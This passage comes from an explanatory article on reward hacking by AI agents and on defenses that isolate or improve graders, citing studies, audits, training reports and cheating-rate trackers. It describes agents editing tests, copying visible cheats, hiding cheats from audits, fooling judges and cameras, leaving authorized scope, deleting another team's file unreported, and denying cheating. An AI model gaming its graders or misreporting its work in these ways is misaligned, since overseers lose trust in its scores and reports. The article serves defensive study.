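| 20% | 8.4 | 7.8 | Cheat openly | 16% |
| 60% | 5.2 | 7.4 | Cheat and hide it | 6% |

Tripling the number of audits makes it worthwhile for the agent to hide its cheating, and the chance of catching the agent falls by more than half. Even auditing every run would not deter this agent, because cheating and hiding it would still be worth 7 points.

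A larger penalty could deter it. Hiding the cheat leaves a net gain of 8 points and a 10% chance of detection in an audit, so the developer needs

$$p>\frac{8}{0.1\,S}=\frac{80}{S}.$$

With a penalty of 1,000 points, auditing slightly more than 8% of runs would be enough. But if the agent could spend 2 points to erase all the evidence, $q$ would be zero and no penalty or number of audits would deter it.

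Gans and Holden derive three conditions under which rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model. The evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must not be able to learn in advance whether it will be audited, and the developer must be able to set penalties larger than the reward for the task. If the agent can easily erase the evidence, the developer has to improve the evidence, make concealment harder, or reduce the gain from cheating, for example by giving credit for stopping.

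Isolation and improvement support each other here. An audit improves the verdict through closer examination of the work, but it needs records that the agent can't change. Adding audits while leaving those records exposed gives an agent more reason to tamper with them. A signed record like the one in *Truthgate* protects the evidence, but it won't deter reward hacking if nobody acts on what it shows.

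According to Gans and Holden, evidence of the main violation in the Hugging Face incident survived the attempts to alter it, but the penalty was too weak to deter the agents. The agents expected at worst to lose credit for the task, and stopping earned nothing, so an unauthorized attempt was never worse for them than giving up. Agents that thought they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. The grader was also fixed in advance, which made it worth studying. If OpenAI had chosen checks at random after the agents finished, the agents could not have learned beforehand which ones they would face.

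Gans and Holden's working paper is theoretical and has not gone through peer review. It assumes that agents understand the audits and respond consistently to penalties. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty written into an AI system's objective may not change which actions it prefers. Real models also learn habits that may persist when cheating brings no advantage.

### Rejected cheats can still spread

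Improving the grader's verdict may not be enough when agents can see each other's submissions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments on teams and networks of coding agents. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems in which one visible test was wrong. Their instructions prohibited special-casing and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

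Agents in a team could read a shared record of earlier submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in that record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also added an AI reviewer that read each submission. It approved only one of 172 cheats, so it graded far better than the faulty test. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected, also cheated. The record still gave them a working example of how to pass the test.

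It is unclear how much of that 34% came from seeing the rejected cheat. In a different experiment, 6% of agents cheated with an empty record, but 44% of agents working alone cheated when their instructions included one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Small changes in the instructions can therefore matter as much as a teammate's example. The strongest evidence comes from the experiments that showed agents identical cheats and changed only the label. Most agents copied a cheat labeled as rejected, and labeling it as accepted led to even more copying.

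Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the earlier code of six neighbors. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so network size alone does not determine whether cheating spreads.

Warnings helped more when they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had not been labeled in the record, but 82% did if it had already been accepted there. A note in the record that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

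The model made a large difference too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The rates may be very different in ordinary teams, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

A developer could isolate the shared record by keeping submissions out of it until they pass hidden tests. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before the system labels work as accepted, but did not test whether removing rejected cheats would stop cheating from spreading. Removing them would at least take away the example, but it would also hide information that honest teammates might need, such as a warning attached to a failed solution.

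### Is it worth closing one leak at a time?

There are serious reasons not to rely on individual repairs. A long task with many tools offers more ways to cheat than a developer can list, and the model keeps searching for them as training continues after each repair. More capable models are better at this search, while developers often find leaks by hand. The model can also learn from the grader on every attempt, but the grader draws on a limited number of human judgments about what people wanted. If the grader still gives its highest score to the wrong behavior, each repair may only delay the next exploit.

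On this view, developers should change what a model can gain from cheating. They could let an agent report that a task is impossible and show evidence that someone else can check, such as a missing file. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less when they could flag a task for a human. But a model rewarded for such reports might claim that a task is impossible when it is only hard. Developers could also update graders with examples of past cheats and examine a random sample of successful runs more closely.

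The case against repairs is stronger when they fix weak criteria than when they restrict access. A new test for the sorting function catches particular mistakes, but there may always be others it misses. If the score file exists only on another machine, the model can't edit it with any program in its workspace, including programs the developer never thought of. Separating the machines this way removes many exploits at once, though the boundary between them could still have flaws.

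OpenAI could have left out tasks that none of its models had solved, given credit for stopping, and checked how agents obtained their flags. None of these repairs required solving the general problem of specifying what people want, so the Hugging Face incident doesn't show that repairs are hopeless.

Zheng and colleagues say isolation takes few resources and brings a large benefit, but is not sufficient by itself. Agents may find some ways around it, but it would be useless only if they replaced nearly every blocked exploit with another that works, and none of these experiments shows that happening.

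Time and cost are also reasons to start with isolation. In Zheng and colleagues' system, checking whether a run respected the boundaries takes less than two minutes and needs no language model. Adding model-based reviews of what the agent's actions meant brings the cost to $5 to $10 per run. A developer who has already blocked access to the answers and the score can devote more of that review to judging the quality of the work.

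## How can one tell which defense a given failure calls for?

A developer who finds an undeserved score can usually choose a defense by asking two questions in this order:

1. Would the score still be wrong if the model had been unable to read or change the grader's code, data, inputs and records?
2. If so, would a competent, independent assessor with the same evidence have seen the error?

The choice of defense depends on what score the grader would have given if the model could not have tampered with the grader or its inputs. Inputs are sources of information about the work, such as a log or a camera feed. They don't include the submitted work, because the model has to be able to choose it. If the score would have been right, the developer needs to isolate the grader. If the score would still have been wrong but the assessor would have noticed the error, the developer needs a better grader.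 If the assessor would have missed the error too, the grader needs better evidence.

In the sorting task, the edited test file calls for isolation. The empty list calls for a better grader, since anyone who looked at the output would notice the missing numbers. Suppose instead that the function drops repeated numbers and a judge sees only three sample outputs. If none of the three original lists contained a repeat, even a more skillful judge could not find the fault without seeing more samples.

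The order matters because answering the second question depends on the records. If the model could have altered them, even an excellent grader might approve bad work.

### Answering the questions in practice

A developer can grade the same submission again on a clean machine with the original tests. If the score falls, the model probably interfered with the grading. This check won't expose answers that the model read from disk, because a copied answer passes again. To catch those, the developer needs to check a record of the model's actions or rerun the model with the answers removed, as Wahi did in the contract-review project.

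It also helps to know whether the error was there from the start. Wahi defines the gap between a system's average score and its average quality on an independent measure:

$$g(\pi)=\hat{J}(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

Subtracting the initial system's gap, $g(\pi_0)$, shows how much optimization has added to the gap. If a judge's average starts at 0.50 when experts would give 0.45, and ends at 0.80 when experts would give 0.50, the gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.30. The score has become less trustworthy, but either tampering or blind spots can cause the growth.

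The second question requires an assessor who doesn't share the grader's mistakes. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) review robots that learn from their own experience and point out that a judge used for both training and evaluation can't reveal a systematic error in its own criterion. One system they discuss, RoboCat, used learned reward models to detect successes during training, but people counted successes in the final evaluation. In another, SILVR, human judgments both filtered the training data and determined the final result on real robots, so the evaluation would have missed anything those judges consistently overlooked.

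A developer also has to check that the assessor is competent. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking, so the benchmark's tasks include planted hacks that a program can detect. A developer could similarly test an assessor by counting how many known hacks it catches, although success on planted hacks doesn't guarantee success on others.

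Some grading errors would be obvious to almost any reader. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how an OpenAI reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI then used their outputs to train further models. Isolating the reward model would have left this preference in place. A person comparing two otherwise similar answers would have had no reason to favor the one that mentioned a goblin. Once those outputs were in the training data, repairing the reward model was no longer enough, because the data reflected the same preference.

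### Nine failures

The table applies the two questions to failures from the earlier sections. The "does not work" column lists measures that would not fix the failure on their own.

| Failure | Still wrong with the grader out of reach? | Would an assessor see it? | What works | What does not work | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited tests | No | Not needed | Scoring with a clean copy of the tests | Stricter tests in a file the model can edit | Blind spots in the original tests |
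| Answers read from disk | No | Not needed | Removing the answers from the workspace | A more accurate check of the answers | Answers the model learned in training |
| Answers found online | Depends on what counts as the grader's data | Not from the answer alone | Blocking the source or using unpublished tasks | A more accurate check of the answers | Deciding which sources are legitimate |
| Special-cased tests | Usually no | Usually, by reading the code | Hidden tests or newly generated inputs | Read-only tests | Code that satisfies simple tests in general |
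| A crash counted as a pass | Yes | Yes, from the log | Requiring a result for every test | A separate grading environment | Bad work that passes once the tests run |
| A faulty test | Yes | Yes | Correcting the test | Locking the test | Other blind spots |
| Flattery of a human rater | Yes | Often | Raters with more time, expertise or knowledge of the outcome | Securing the ratings | Tastes that all the raters share |
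| Text addressed to a model judge | Yes | Yes | A judge that treats the submission only as material to assess | Locking the judge's weights and instructions | False claims that look like evidence |
| Gradual influence on a user's preferences | Yes | Unclear | Removing the reward for influence, in part | Securing the ratings or collecting more from the same user | Deciding which preferences should count |

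A wrong label in the grader's data can call for either defense, depending on how it got there. In Wahi's project, corrupted labels led the system to remove correct compliance rules from its prompt. If a model had altered the labels, isolating them would have helped. If a person or a faulty program had corrupted them, isolating them would only have preserved the mistake.

### Failures that resist the division

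When a model special-cases the tests, a developer can hide them, which is isolation, or generate new inputs each time, which makes the grader more accurate. The developer can also combine the two by giving the model a few visible examples to practice on and scoring its code on inputs generated after the code is finished. The model then keeps much of the feedback it would lose if all the tests were hidden.

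For answers found online, the first question has no definite answer until someone decides what counts as the grader's data. A published answer key clearly counts, even if it is on someone else's website, but a forum post that solves half of the task is harder to classify.

Separating a submission from a model judge's instructions should work better against commands than against false claims. Some evidence that it works against commands comes from agents that read emails and files. The company Reflection tested a short policy telling agents to ignore instructions in the material they retrieved. In one of the two tests reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the policy reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T, and from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. The models were agents, not judges, and the attack was one fixed message that did not adapt to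 the policy.

Gradual influence on a user is the hardest case. Suppose a year of using a news app has made someone fond of angry articles, and the person now sincerely rates them highly. The developer can't isolate the person's preferences from the app while the person keeps reading it. An assessor would first have to decide whether to apply the person's current preferences, last year's, or the ones the person would have had without the app. Ratings from people who have never used the app could show that its users' tastes have changed, but not whether the change was bad, since some users may have learned something. Decoupled approval and counterfactual reward functions might weaken the incentive to influence people, but somebody still has to choose which preferences to apply.

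### Moving the camera or editing the checker

A robot can exploit a grader through its code or its inputs. Suppose the grader is a program that uses a camera image to decide whether a robot arm is holding an object. If the robot can edit the program, the developer should remove that access, because the robot doesn't need it to grasp the object. But the robot might instead move the camera to an angle from which the gripper only appears to hold the object. The program would then run as written but give the wrong result.

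When a robot fools its grader by moving a camera, the right defense depends on whether the task requires the robot to control that camera. If the camera only serves the grader, the developer can isolate it by bolting it to the wall. But if it is mounted on the robot's wrist, locking it in place would also stop the robot from doing the task honestly. The developer then needs to improve the grader with evidence that doesn't depend on that view, such as a second camera or a force sensor.

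Better evidence can also reveal faults unrelated to tampering. Luo and colleagues describe a grasping robot whose grader detects only whether the object has left the table. That signal is informative while the robot mostly misses. A more skillful robot may lift objects faster but squeeze them hard enough to damage them. An assessor who saw only the lift signal could not detect this, but one who also had a force measurement could.

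Luo and colleagues distinguish adding the force measurement, which serves the original goal of a secure lift without damage, from changing that goal so that a fast lift counts as a success even if it causes damage. They recommend documenting, with every update to a grader, which requirements stay the same and which previously missed failures the grader now detects. They also want a fixed set of examples that covers old and new failures, because a grader retrained only on recent failures may no longer detect earlier ones.

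### Both defenses in one training system

Reflection combined isolation and improvement when it trained Beam, a model whose weights it released publicly. For software tasks, Beam wrote a patch and a set of tests determined whether it passed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes several layers of defense around this step:

| Layer | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the patch in a separate environment | Changes the model made to its own workspace | A bad patch that passes, or a patch that alters the tests from inside |
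| Removing later changes from the project's history | Copying the original developer's fix | A fix the model remembers or finds elsewhere |
| Auditing the tests before training | Tests that accept incomplete work | Faults that the auditing models also overlook |
| A model judge that inspects passing patches | Edited tests, hardcoded answers and exploited weaknesses | Hacks the judge doesn't recognize |

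In the audit of the tests, a model first wrote down the requirements it could find in the task description and the code, before seeing the hidden tests or the reference solution. It then checked whether violating each requirement would make a test fail, and tried to write incomplete solutions that passed. Another model looked for the opposite fault, tests that rejected reasonable solutions. In the sorting task, the first model might find that no test checks for missing numbers, then confirm the gap by submitting the empty list.

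The judge that inspected passing work received only the final patch. It could detect hardcoded answers, but if Beam had copied a good fix from the history, the patch might have looked just like honest work. Cleaning the history protects against this copying, which the judge would have trouble detecting.

When the judge flagged a patch as a hack, Beam received the same reward as for a failed attempt of equal length. If Beam could not solve a task without hacking, getting caught therefore brought no extra penalty. Gans and Holden saw the same weakness in the penalties at Hugging Face. Reflection reduced this incentive to hack on command-line tasks by discarding those that a strong model repeatedly failed.

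Including the judge's verdict in the reward can also train the model to exploit what the judge misses, as happened with Wong and colleagues' models. Reflection updated the judge's rubric during training as Beam discovered new hacks. It also monitored Beam's written reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat, but did not train directly against the monitor's findings. The monitor is more likely to stay useful because training does not directly reward Beam for fooling it.

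The report's account of these layers gives no figure for how much cheating each one prevented. It comes closest to a comparison for command-line tasks, where the grader at first ran in the same environment as the agent. Reflection found that this setup generally didn't withstand reward hacking, so it moved the grader to a separate environment. To measure one layer's effect, Reflection would have needed to repeat at least part of the training without that layer. The full run had more than 100 million attempts over four weeks, so repeating it all would have been very expensive, but a smaller experiment might have been enough.

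Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measured how the finished model behaved. In a hacking exercise that Beam could solve within the authorized scope, it never left that scope in five attempts. When leaving the scope was the only way to finish, it left in four of five attempts. In 6 of 44 attempts, it also adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests. The samples are small, and the results reflect everything in Beam's training, so they can't show which layer helped.

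### What the defenses cost

Isolation mostly takes engineering time for each task, while a judge costs money for each attempt. This difference can be enormous in training. Houlamy and colleagues spent a median of about $10 per task on conversion to SplitBench. Reflection trained Beam on nearly a million tasks, and converting that many at the same price would cost about $10 million. Zheng and colleagues' model-based review costs at least $5 per run, so reviewing 100 million attempts would cost at least $500 million. These prices are for different kinds of work, and Reflection's own judge was presumably much cheaper, since it read only patches that had passed. Still, the calculation shows why developers reserve expensive review for selected attempts.

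Improving the tests can also cost a developer good tasks. Reflection started with several million tasks and discarded most of them. In one review of its software tasks, models judged three criteria with three independent calls each, and a single valid objection was enough to reject the task. If each call wrongly objected to a sound task 5% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of losing that task would be

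$$1-0.95^9\approx 37\%.$$

The real loss would be smaller if the calls tended to make the same mistakes, but then the extra calls would also catch fewer bad tasks.

Isolation has a different hidden drawback, which is lost feedback. Hidden tests, blocked networks and withheld explanations remove information that a model may need to work honestly or a grader may need to reach a fair verdict, and this loss recurs on every task even after the engineering is finished.

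Each additional batch of human labels also tends to help less than the one before. On robots, a label may also require someone to reset the scene and watch another attempt. Luo and colleagues describe a method called AnyRank that needs up to 50% fewer robot trials than earlier rigorous methods, because it assigns more trials to controllers that are hard to tell apart. A developer could similarly concentrate human review of text or code on cases where graders disagree, as long as reviewers also check some randomly chosen cases to catch errors that all the graders share.

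Published figures for training effort often leave out work on the grader. For example, Luo and colleagues note that the robot-learning study FIERCE reports 300 practice attempts per condition on each real task, but excludes the work of adapting and calibrating its evaluator. A developer who plans from such a figure may underestimate the work needed to keep a grader accurate as the model changes.

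### How often current models still cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which drew press coverage in early December 2026, found large differences between models in how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It averages each of 20 models' cheating rates over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* lists other results from the tracker, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

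Small differences between low scores mean little. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan ran each variant five times, so cheating in one of five runs of a single scenario could produce a score of 0.8%.

The rates also don't show which defense a developer should choose, because they combine tampering with the scorer, shortcuts that defeat the purpose of the task, and actions that cross a boundary. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. If the grader measured only free space, the score would be wrong even with the grader fully protected. An assessor who knew who was using the file would see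 the problem, so the grader needs that information. The developer could also stop the agent from deleting other teams' files, but that would protect the files rather than the grader.

A model with a low rate in these scenarios may still cheat often elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Most of them would not admit it when asked, so asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for keeping a record of its actions.

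A third defense is to train models not to exploit graders. The spread in Gray Swan's results suggests that training can make a large difference, although the rates alone don't show what the companies did differently. Asking a model not to cheat is easier but unreliable. A plain instruction nearly stopped Sonnet 5.5 from special-casing tests in *Truthgate*, but MIRI cites a test in which a model hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% of the time when asked to use only the methods the designer likely intended. Even a model that never tries to cheat needs an accurate grader, because a weak test will still pass a sorting function that mistakenly drops repeated numbers.
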